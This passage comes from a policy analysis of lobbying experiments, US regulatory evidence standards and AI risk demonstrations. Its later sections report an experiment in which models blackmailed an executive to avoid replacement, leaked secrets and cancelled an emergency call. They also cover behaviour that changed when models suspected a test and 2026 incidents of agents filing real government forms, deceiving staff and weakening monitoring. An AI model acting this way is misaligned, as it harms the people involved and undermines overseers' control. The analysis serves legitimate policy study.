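| Receiving the survey results | −30 (−57.5 to 0) | −25 (−62.5 to 17.5) |
| Having similar colleagues who received them | −22.5 (−32.5 to −2.5) | −15 (−32.5 to 20) |

Coppock withdrew his conclusion that the information had spread, and said the experiment was too small to detect any spread. The corrected interval for the direct effect also includes zero. The correction doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson, who used the same votes to answer a simpler question, but one vote in one small legislature is limited evidence.

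*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion, and so misjudged what their voters wanted. The New Mexico survey may have worked better because it covered proposals that legislators were about to vote on.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment on a grassroots email campaign to legislators in New Hampshire. He called its effect on them "substantial", as quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year and gives most of them no staff of their own, so an email there has a good chance of reaching the legislator personally.

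Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls in Michigan. Legislators who received at least one call from a constituent asking them to support a certain bill were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support it, whatever their party and however competitive their district, according to Bergan (2015), *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. An abstract of the study reprinted in Washington Monthly gives the effect as about 12 percentage points. Michigan has only 148 legislators. If half of them got calls and the vote was close, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 16 points, so the true effect might be much smaller or much larger than 12 points.

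Camp and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan (2020) that varied who called state legislators about an interest group's bill. A call from the group's employee made legislators no more likely to support the bill, but there was some sign that calls from constituents increased support.

### A one-page briefing

Unlike these experiments, the one in Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) gave legislators research about policies. It took place in a Southern state that he doesn't name, where legislators work part-time and have little staff. Zelizer chose sixteen bills meant to help military veterans and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, leaving out party leaders. Each member received a briefing on four of the bills, picked at random. He could therefore compare 1,216 pairs of a member and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without, instead of just 76 members.

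A staffer from the legislature's bipartisan veterans' caucus gave the briefings in person. He brought a one-page report on each bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed changes and their cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a public scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The staffer did not ask for support, and the caucus endorsed none of the bills. All 76 members agreed to a meeting.

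Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills the staffer had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between members and between bills, Zelizer estimates the effect at 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 8.4. That is a rise of about 60 per cent, but from a low base, so the staffer gained about one extra cosponsor for every 19 briefings.

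The briefings probably did more than make members aware that the bills existed. Zelizer found an effect of 5.8 points on bills that reached a floor vote, which members would have heard of anyway, and 5.2 points on the others.

Nearly all the effect came from members who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. For a member with an average record of doing so, a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, while members who rarely did so hardly reacted. Zelizer offers two explanations. Members may trust information more when it carries a like-minded sponsor's name. Or the briefing may have made every member slightly more willing to sign, which was enough only for those who were already close to signing. Either way, the staffer mostly found support among members who were likely to be sympathetic, and these are roughly the members lobbyists choose to visit.

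Only six of the sixteen bills reached the floor, and only one drew any opposition there. That bill had a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it. Of the 21 members briefed on it, 16 (76 per cent) voted yes, compared with 51 of the 55 others (93 per cent), a gap of only three or four votes. Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards and warns that it may not be typical, but he thinks learning about the flaw put members off.

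However, the sponsor corrected the error after the briefings, and apparently before the vote. If so, the briefed members withheld support from a bill that no longer contained the error, perhaps because they remembered the warning and had missed the correction. Legislators could likewise keep reacting to an alarming test of an AI model after the developer has fixed the problem.

### Following a colleague

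Zelizer used the same method to study cue-taking, in which a legislator adopts a colleague's position instead of studying the bill herself. Most members of this legislature share an office suite with a colleague of their choosing, often a friend from a neighbouring district. Because Zelizer had allocated the briefings at random, he could compare unbriefed members whose officemate received a briefing on a bill with unbriefed members whose officemate did not. Any reliable difference between the two groups must have come through the officemate.

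In two such experiments, Zelizer found that members followed their officemates. Briefing both members of a suite also had more effect than the separate effects of briefing each would predict. He concludes that cues decide a far greater share of positions than earlier studies had suggested. One of those earlier studies, which was not experimental, estimated the share at about 10 per cent of votes. In interviews and surveys, legislators have said that cues matter in 40 to 75 per cent of their votes.

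The experiments can't show what happened between officemates. A briefed member may have explained the bill to her officemate, or the officemate may have just noticed that she had signed it. Their assistants share a common room, so they may have discussed the bill instead.

Research on the US Congress that used the random assignment of office space found little sign that neighbours influenced one another. This is compatible with Zelizer's finding, because the legislators Zelizer studied chose their neighbours and members of Congress don't. On this reading, personal ties matter more than nearby offices. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study that is consistent with this. When a member joined a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with that member began voting with the member more often on the committee's subject.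 Committee seats weren't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues that legislators decide as members of a group, so changing one mind can change others. In a third experiment, reported in his dissertation, legislators deliberated about bills in groups, which seems to have made the coalitions behind bills less partisan. Because legislators take cues from each other, an advocate's briefing can also influence the votes of legislators who did not attend, though nobody has yet shown that this influence spreads beyond an office or a circle of friends.

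### Four lobbying experiments that found nothing

Camp and colleagues tested whether policy information also works when a lobbyist delivers it. The first of their four experiments took place in the same Southern legislature in 2016, again with sixteen veterans' bills. Some members met the caucus staffer, and others got the same information from a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and campaigned for veterans. This comes close to comparing two messengers who deliver the same message, which the congressional outreach trial could not do.

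The estimated effect of the veteran's briefings on cosponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −5 to 3. Members who met the staffer cosponsored 27 per cent of the bills he covered, compared with 16 per cent in the control group, but two of his bills happened to be unusually popular. After adjusting for this, his estimated effect was 4 points, plus or minus 6.

Camp and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that the staffer influenced legislators and the advocate did not. The staffer's effect could be zero, and the gap of about 5 points between the two men could easily be due to chance. Better evidence that the staffer influenced legislators comes from Zelizer's original experiment the year before, in which the same staffer had an effect of 5 points.

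The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. Each included about 200 legislators. In the second and third, a college's lobbyist asked all of them to post on Twitter in support of two education programmes in the state budget, and sent each legislator a one-page research report on one of the two, chosen at random. Requests without a report served as the control. In the fourth, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators a similar request about student aid, and the other 100 got no email.

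| Experiment | Endorsed the request, control group | Endorsed it, treated group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (2016) | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 (2017) | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 (2018) | 0% | 0% |

These results are less discouraging for lobbyists than they look. Budget items don't get cosponsors or separate votes, so the researchers counted tweets, and hardly anyone tweeted. The first two rows cover about 21 endorsements in total. In the last experiment, nobody in either group endorsed anything, so we can't tell whether the email was useless or whether legislators would have ignored the request no matter who sent it.

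Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022), in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for an education budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyists took the staff member to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. If that result holds up, where they met mattered more than the facts the lobbyists presented.

### Comparing the effects

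| What legislators received | Where | What changed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| District survey results (Butler and Nickerson) | New Mexico | Votes | More votes in line with local opinion |
| Constituents' emails (Bergan) | New Hampshire | Votes | "Substantial" |
| Constituents' calls (Bergan and Cole) | Michigan | Support for a bill | About 12 points |
| Staffer's briefing (Zelizer) | Southern state | Cosponsorship | 5 points (1.6 to 8.4) |
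| Warning of a flawed bill (Zelizer) | Southern state | Votes on one bill | −17 points (−34 to 1) |
| Officemate's briefing (Zelizer) | Southern state | Cosponsorship | Positive |
| Advocate's briefing (Camp and colleagues) | Southern state | Cosponsorship | −1 point (−5 to 3) |
| Lobbyist's emailed research (Camp and colleagues) | Northern state | Tweets | About −1 point, indistinguishable from zero |

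On these figures, hearing from voters moves legislators more than hearing about research does. But the studies measured different outcomes, and a one-point change in cosponsorship is not equivalent to a one-point change in votes. In the Southern legislature, members cosponsored less than a tenth of the veterans' bills but voted for nearly all of those that reached the floor. Because members sign few bills, cosponsorship is a better sign of their priorities than a routine yes vote. Bills need votes to pass, however, and the only evidence that research changes votes is that a few members backed away from a single flawed bill.

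The calls to Michigan legislators also gave them different information from the briefings. A call shows that at least one voter is paying attention, which is clearly useful to a legislator who wants to be re-elected. A briefing explains what the bill does, and she has a use for that mainly when she is undecided on the merits or afraid of backing a foolish bill.

Journals may also have favoured the more striking results. Suppose a message shifts votes by 5 points, and many researchers each test it in a chamber of 100 members. Only about 8 per cent of these tests will give a statistically significant result. Those results will show effects of at least about 20 points, four times the real one, and some will be in the wrong direction. If journals published only the significant studies, readers would think the message was much more powerful than it is. The experiments on constituents' views are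 small enough for this to be a concern. Camp and colleagues did publish their null results, and they suspect legislators must ignore most appeals, since lobbyists, party leaders, callers and journalists can't all have large effects on the same vote.

### From state legislatures to Congress

Zelizer's legislators were unusually short of information. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. After that, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. A page of facts is more useful there than in Congress, where members have larger staffs, research agencies and many lobbyists. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as well known as Obamacare.

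No comparable experiment on votes in Congress seems to exist. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with donors was too small to detect an effect on cosponsorship. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) models members' roll-call votes on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, using campaign contributions to estimate who lobbied whom. It finds that lobbying has modest effects and that conservative groups lobby most where voters are already conservative. Contributions only roughly indicate whom lobbyists met, and a model can't replace random assignment, but the results give no reason to expect larger effects in Congress.

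The issues were also politically safe. Almost every politician likes veterans, so a member who cosponsored a bill after a briefing took little risk with her party or her voters. By autumn 2026, a Republican who cosponsored an AI safety bill risked contradicting the president. A briefing might still help such a member understand the bill, but cosponsoring it would be a greater political risk.

It is still unclear whether a long campaign would work better than one meeting. Because Camp and colleagues tested the same two education programmes in 2016 and 2017, some legislators got the report on a programme in both years, some in one and some in neither. Those who got it twice endorsed the lobbyist's request 1.2 per cent of the time (one endorsement), compared with 2.4 per cent (two endorsements) for those who never got it. That is too few endorsements to show whether persistence helps. The researchers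 add that they stepped in late, when the bills were mostly finished, and that lobbyists may have more influence during drafting.

### No test of an AI risk demonstration

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have shown an AI risk demonstration to randomly chosen legislators and then compared their cosponsorships or votes with those of other legislators.

The existing experiments are a poor substitute for a test of AI risk demonstrations, because the messages that worked were about bills, while a demonstration is about a model. The staffer told members what a bill would change and what it would cost, and the callers in Michigan asked for support for a particular bill. An experimenter who paired a demonstration with a page on the bill would also need a group that got only the page, to measure what the demonstration added.

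Zelizer's method of getting more data from a small sample would not work for AI risk demonstrations. He could brief a member on four veterans' bills and use the other twelve for comparison because learning about one bill should not affect her view of another. A legislator who has watched a model blackmail somebody will remember it when she considers every other AI bill. The researcher would have to show the demonstration to some members and not to others, and assign officemates as a unit, since they would discuss it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in cosponsorship from 8 to 13 per cent on a single bill, the experiment would need nearly 1,200 members. That is about one in six US state legislators, or every member of eight average-sized legislatures, all considering much the same bill.

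## What regulators must show, and whether AI laboratory tests meet the standard

A US agency that wrote a rule because of an AI demonstration might have to defend it in court, whereas legislators never have to defend their votes there. Courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. How much more an agency has to prove depends on the statute that gives it power over the subject. These statutes differ so much that the same laboratory result can be useless to one agency and decisive for another.

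### What judges expect of an agency

The leading case is about seat belts. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency cancelled the order before it took effect. The agency reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars and owners would detach them.

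In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily when it canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. It had also dismissed as unrepresentative surveys in which drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts. The Court said the agency could doubt the surveys but had to explain why people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt would bother to detach an automatic one.

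Judges still use the test from that case. An agency fails it by relying on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting its own evidence, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to attribute to its expertise. The test also applies to repeals, so an agency that scrapped an AI rule would need evidence too. Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat a rule, because the Court accepted that agencies often have to decide before the data settle a question. They must still explain how the evidence led to their decision. In another 1983 case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

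Some statutes and most formal hearings require "substantial evidence", which means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough to support the conclusion. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that this threshold is not high, and appeals courts often treat the test as the same as arbitrary-and-capricious review when the dispute is about facts.

A well-documented AI test could satisfy either standard. If an agency reported how researchers built the scenario, how many runs they did and what happened, and then answered its critics, it would have done roughly what the Court asked for in *State Farm*. It would still have to show whatever its statute requires.

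### How big a risk has to be

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA argued that nobody had proved any level safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

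The Supreme Court threw the rule out in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk and that a lower one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. He didn't require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to err on the side of protecting workers. Only three other justices joined his reasoning, and it concerned a single statute, but OSHA has followed it ever since.

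OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, nine years after it first did so, now supported by a risk estimate. It calculated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million.

A more precautionary statute can lighten the burden of proof. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. No study had separated the harm done by lead in petrol from the harm done by lead in paint, food or water. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order anyway and declined to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

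### Red No. 3 and the rats

Congress can also decide in advance that a particular laboratory result is enough. It added the Delaney Clause to the rules on food additives in 1958 and on colourings in 1960. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a colouring that causes cancer in people or animals.

In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Male rats fed large amounts of the dye had developed thyroid tumours. The FDA said that the dye caused the tumours through a hormonal process that occurs in male rats and not in humans, that people typically eat much less of it than the rats did, and that studies in people and other animals had not shown the effect. The FDA didn't claim that the dye had harmed anybody, and the Delaney Clause didn't require it to.

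In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it calculated that the risk to people was trivial. For one of them, Orange No. 17, it put the lifetime risk at one in 19 billion at most, far smaller than Stevens's example of an insignificant risk in the benzene decision. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court ruled that the clause allowed no exceptions, however small the risk.

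The FDA was slow to apply the clause. It had accepted the rat evidence by 1990, when it ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics and creams, but it allowed the dye in food for another 35 years. It acted after consumer groups petitioned it in 2022.

Congress could write a similar clause for AI, for example by banning the release of any model that tries to disable its monitoring in a government test. An agency would then not have to prove that the result predicts behaviour in ordinary use, just as the FDA didn't have to prove that results in rats predict results in people. But such a clause would also block harmless models, and developers could train a model to pass that one test without making it any safer, which manufacturers can't do with a dye.

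### What changed in 2024 and 2025

For forty years, US courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer to an agency's findings of fact and to its choices within the powers Congress clearly gave it.

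Loper Bright therefore barely changed the evidence an agency needs, but it matters a great deal for AI because most of the statutes an agency could use are older than the technology. Suppose an agency decided that a law on dangerous products covered an AI model that blackmails people. Before 2024, it could have won by showing that its reading of the law was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one, and more laboratory tests would not help it do that.

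President Trump's May 2025 order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" says the science federal agencies use should, among other things, be reproducible, open about its uncertainties, peer-reviewed without bias and free of conflicts of interest. It also says agencies should rely on "highly unlikely" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. Many scientists objected that the order lets political appointees overrule findings they dislike. The order gives companies no new right to sue, and a later president can revoke it.

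AI safety tests meet some of these conditions better than others. Researchers can publish their code, so others can rerun a test while the model is still available. But the company that sells a model often runs the tests on it, which is a conflict of interest, and researchers deliberately build unlikely scenarios to bring out dangerous behaviour. An official who wanted to ignore a demonstration could cite the order, though one who wanted to use it could reply that unlikely scenarios are relevant to what a model is capable of.

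### The blackmail experiment in full

The best-known demonstration is the one that worried Representative Dunn. For *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, researchers at Anthropic invented a company called Summit Bridge and had an AI model handle the company's email under the name Alex. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 3.6 read the emails on a simulated desktop. For the main experiment, they gave the emails as text to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

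Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to use the affair to stop the replacement. Another Claude model sorted most of the transcripts.

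They then removed one pressure at a time. In one variation, the replacement had the same goals as Alex, so only the threat of replacement remained. In another, Alex faced no threat of replacement, but its goals conflicted with the company's direction, and a supposed rival asked it for secret blueprints. The table shows seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement has different goals | Blackmail: replacement has the same goals | Leaked blueprints: goals conflict, no replacement |
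|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the control condition, the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. No model blackmailed anyone, although the affair was still in the emails. One model leaked a document in one of 100 runs. This control is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the pressure caused the behaviour. But zero cases in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

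Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In another fictional scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model cancelled the call for help in 65 per cent of runs. Anthropic called this scenario extremely contrived.

Anthropic's other caveats include most of the points critics later made. The researchers had written the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way out. Other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and the people next in line agreed with Kyle. The affair and the replacement appeared close together in a short set of emails, which may have prompted models to use the affair to prevent the replacement, as if the details had been included for that purpose. The company also said it didn't expect such scenarios to be common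 for the models of the time.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the scenario was contrived and left the models almost no alternatives. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, law professor Salib (2025) replies that the researchers pushed the models much less than in earlier work, where they had told a model that nothing mattered except its goal. He accepts that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't ruled it out, but he still finds the result worrying because companies replace AI systems all the time.

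He overstates two points. He writes that the models misbehaved at high rates under all the conditions, but seven of the 16 blackmailed in 6 per cent of runs or fewer when the replacement shared Alex's goals. And although companies often replace AI systems, it is much rarer for the system to know a damaging secret about the person in charge and have no other way to object.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It said the situation was real in 107 runs and blackmailed in 59 of those, or 55 per cent. It said it was being tested in 324 runs and blackmailed in 21 of those, or 6.5 per cent. Salib reasonably concludes that tests may understate the danger, though he and Anthropic both acknowledge that what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect what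 drives its behaviour. Test recognition casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. A few months later, Anthropic reported very little blackmail from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of research on whether AI models scheme against their developers, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited by a chimpanzee's apparent sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers make similar mistakes when they rely on striking transcripts, leave out control conditions and describe models as if they had human motives. Several of them work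 at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, so it would be hard to argue that they don't take AI risk seriously.

The blackmail study follows their advice fairly well. It has a control condition, counts outcomes over 100 runs, and varies one cause at a time. Its wording follows the advice less well, because Anthropic writes that models "calculated" and "chose harm", which goes further than the counts do. A regulator could cite the counts without using that wording.

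Finally, the models in the study are old. A 1980s rat study still applied to Red No. 3 in 2025 because the dye hadn't changed, but a developer may withdraw an AI model before a rule about it gets through public comments and a lawsuit. Anthropic published its code, so an agency can rerun the test on the next model, but the developer may have trained that model on the published scenario. An agency would do better to keep changing the scenarios and to write a rule requiring developers to run tests and report the results.

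### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2025 the study's defenders had no real cases to point to. By autumn 2026 they had dozens, though few resembled the experiment.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed visa applications on a live US government website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one. It filed 20 incomplete applications, 19 of them in August, and the State Department processed none. Lau and colleagues report that another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Also in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and had weakened the company's monitoring.

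These cases show that AI systems have acted against their operators' wishes outside scenarios written by researchers. The OpenAI case is closest to the laboratory finding because the agents concealed their actions from the people supervising them. But none of the three cases involved blackmail, and the accounts include no mention of a threat to replace the model. The cases support the general worry about AI agents that overstep, but provide little evidence about self-preservation.

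Most of the incidents, like the blackmail, happened during training or testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases that four companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. In some of Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but their machines were connected to the internet.

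That detail supports a sceptical reading. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that logs showed the systems following their instructions rather than acting on their own. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target but mistakenly connect it to a real one, the model may have done what they asked. The visa case, which Anthropic disclosed after Ferguson spoke, fits his description less well, because nobody had told the model to use the live site.

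To meet the benzene standard, a regulator would need to multiply the chance that a model in ordinary use ends up in a situation like Alex's by the chance that it then does harm. The experiment puts the second chance at 96 per cent for one model in one scenario. Nobody has measured the first, though incidents in ordinary use could help to estimate it. If it is one in a thousand, the overall risk is also about one in a thousand, which Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. If it is one in a billion, so is the overall risk, and he would have thrown the rule out. More laboratory runs of the same scenario would hardly narrow that range.

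Incident reports could show how large the risk is, but only if regulators also know how many tasks the agents carried out. Thirty incidents in a million tasks is a much greater risk than thirty in ten billion, and the published tallies don't include the number of tasks.

### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 30 governments backed, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI abilities can arrive suddenly, a government that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prepare, but one that acts early on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

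Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a lot of evidence before acting is less neutral than it sounds. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades to delay rules. AI companies control much of the evidence because they decide which tests to run and what to publish. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. A high standard of proof therefore favours inaction on the risks that are hardest to study.

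They think governments should start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models, report incidents and give outside researchers access, rather than act on hunches. Such rules burden companies less than restrictions on what they may build, so governments can justify them with weaker evidence.

In the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and 18 colleagues (2025) put more weight on evidence. They want governments to decide what to regulate based on scientific understanding, not hype. But they also want policy to help produce evidence faster, and recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, watch for harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. These recommendations overlap heavily with those of Casper and colleagues.

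People who disagree about the danger can still agree on these measures. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new kind of model will cause harm worth 100, and a restriction that costs 10 would prevent it. The restriction isn't worth imposing, because it prevents only 5 in harm on average. Now suppose a reporting rule that costs 0.5 would reveal in time whether the model is dangerous. Regulators could then restrict the model only if it was dangerous, saving 90 (the harm of 100 minus the restriction's cost of 10) in 5 per cent of cases. That is 4.5 on average, for a net gain of 4. If the reports had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the harm, the net gain would still be 1.75.

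People still disagree about what to do if the evidence will come too late or can't be collected. Those who think the harm could be irreversible and arrive without warning see little value in a reporting rule and want restrictions sooner. Opponents answer that the same argument would justify restricting almost anything, since a speaker can always claim a harm large enough to outweigh the lack of evidence. They add that reporting rules cost small companies money and tend to grow. These arguments aren't specific to AI, but the pace of AI makes the harm from waiting harder to estimate than it was for benzene.

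### What regulators can do now

The European Union has the clearest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a risk to the whole Union. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

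A laboratory test can meet that standard far more easily than the benzene standard, because a concern can be serious before anyone has estimated how often the harm would occur. European courts haven't yet said how much substantiation they expect. A developer would probably raise all the objections that critics raised against the blackmail study.

No US agency has comparable power over AI models in general. The Commerce Department's testing centre relies on developers' agreement to evaluate their models, and that agreement gives it no power to stop a release based on its findings. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

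The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and sue them, but for the narrower purpose of policing unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. On 14 October 2026 the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not taken action against either company, Infobae reports.

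The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes the FTC as focusing on whether the companies took reasonable precautions and whether they made misleading claims about their products. A laboratory test can matter to these questions even if it doesn't reliably measure how often a model misbehaves. If a company told customers that its model was safe after its own tests had shown otherwise, the tests are evidence of what it knew. The visa applications would be harder to use, since it isn't obvious which consumer they injured.

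The investigation could also reduce the supply of evidence. It covers both companies and METR, which they used to examine their incidents. If disclosure leads to a subpoena, a company has a reason to test less or write less down. Mandatory reporting would weaken that incentive, because failing to report would also be an offence.

For now, incident reporting is closer to an instruction than a law. After the visa disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies had a national security duty to report incidents and fix any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that nobody explained how the government would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the group, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting.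 Its recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027.

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists practices such as watching for unexpected behaviour, confirming that the problem is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government. Companies can ignore the practices because they are voluntary. For the same reason, the agencies didn't have to meet the benzene standard or survive a lawsuit, which is partly why they could publish the practices only a week after the visa disclosure.

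The TechRadar piece complains that the practices are written for developers and do little for the organisations whose systems the agents entered. It reports that the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach.

Some proposals before Congress would let an agency stop a model, and their wording would determine whether a laboratory test could be enough to justify doing so. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a business leaders' group wants the government to be able to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk, and that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting. Anthropic's draft bill would require a risk to be both foreseeable and imminent. The blackmail experiment might show that a risk is foreseeable,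 but it used a fictional company and an unlikely chain of events, so a government lawyer would struggle to prove from it alone that the risk was imminent.

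## Staged demonstrations of danger in other fields and what followed

Engineers, computer scientists and virologists staged demonstrations to warn of dangers long before anyone tested an AI model for blackmail. Officials responded to some within days and to others hardly at all. The cases support only part of the hypothesis that a demonstration leads to quick action where an official already has the power to act, and to slow legislation or none where a new law is needed.

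### The Aurora generator

On 4 March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by remote command. They opened its circuit breakers long enough for it to slip out of step with the grid, and the strain tore it apart. The test lasted three minutes, and the Department of Homeland Security had spent nearly a year and over $2 million on it, according to Waltman's *Aurora*. Officials from Washington, power company executives and staff of NERC, which writes reliability standards for the grid, watched on a live feed. Zetter's *The True Story of the Computer Worm* describes their "stunned silence".

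NERC sent power companies an advisory in June 2007 that they were free to ignore. Somebody then leaked the video to the press. That October James Langevin, the chairman of a House subcommittee, announced that members would see the video at a hearing and asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to find out what the companies had done (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009).

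FERC planned to make the companies report, but trade associations worried about confidentiality, so its staff interviewed volunteers instead. Kelliher (2008), then FERC's chairman, told Congress in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security* that none of the more than 20 companies had ignored the advisory, but their responses varied widely and all of them wanted more technical information. The video had shown the danger but not how to fix it. One of NERC's experts later told SC Magazine, in *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*, that NERC itself had lacked the engineering details when it wrote the advisory.

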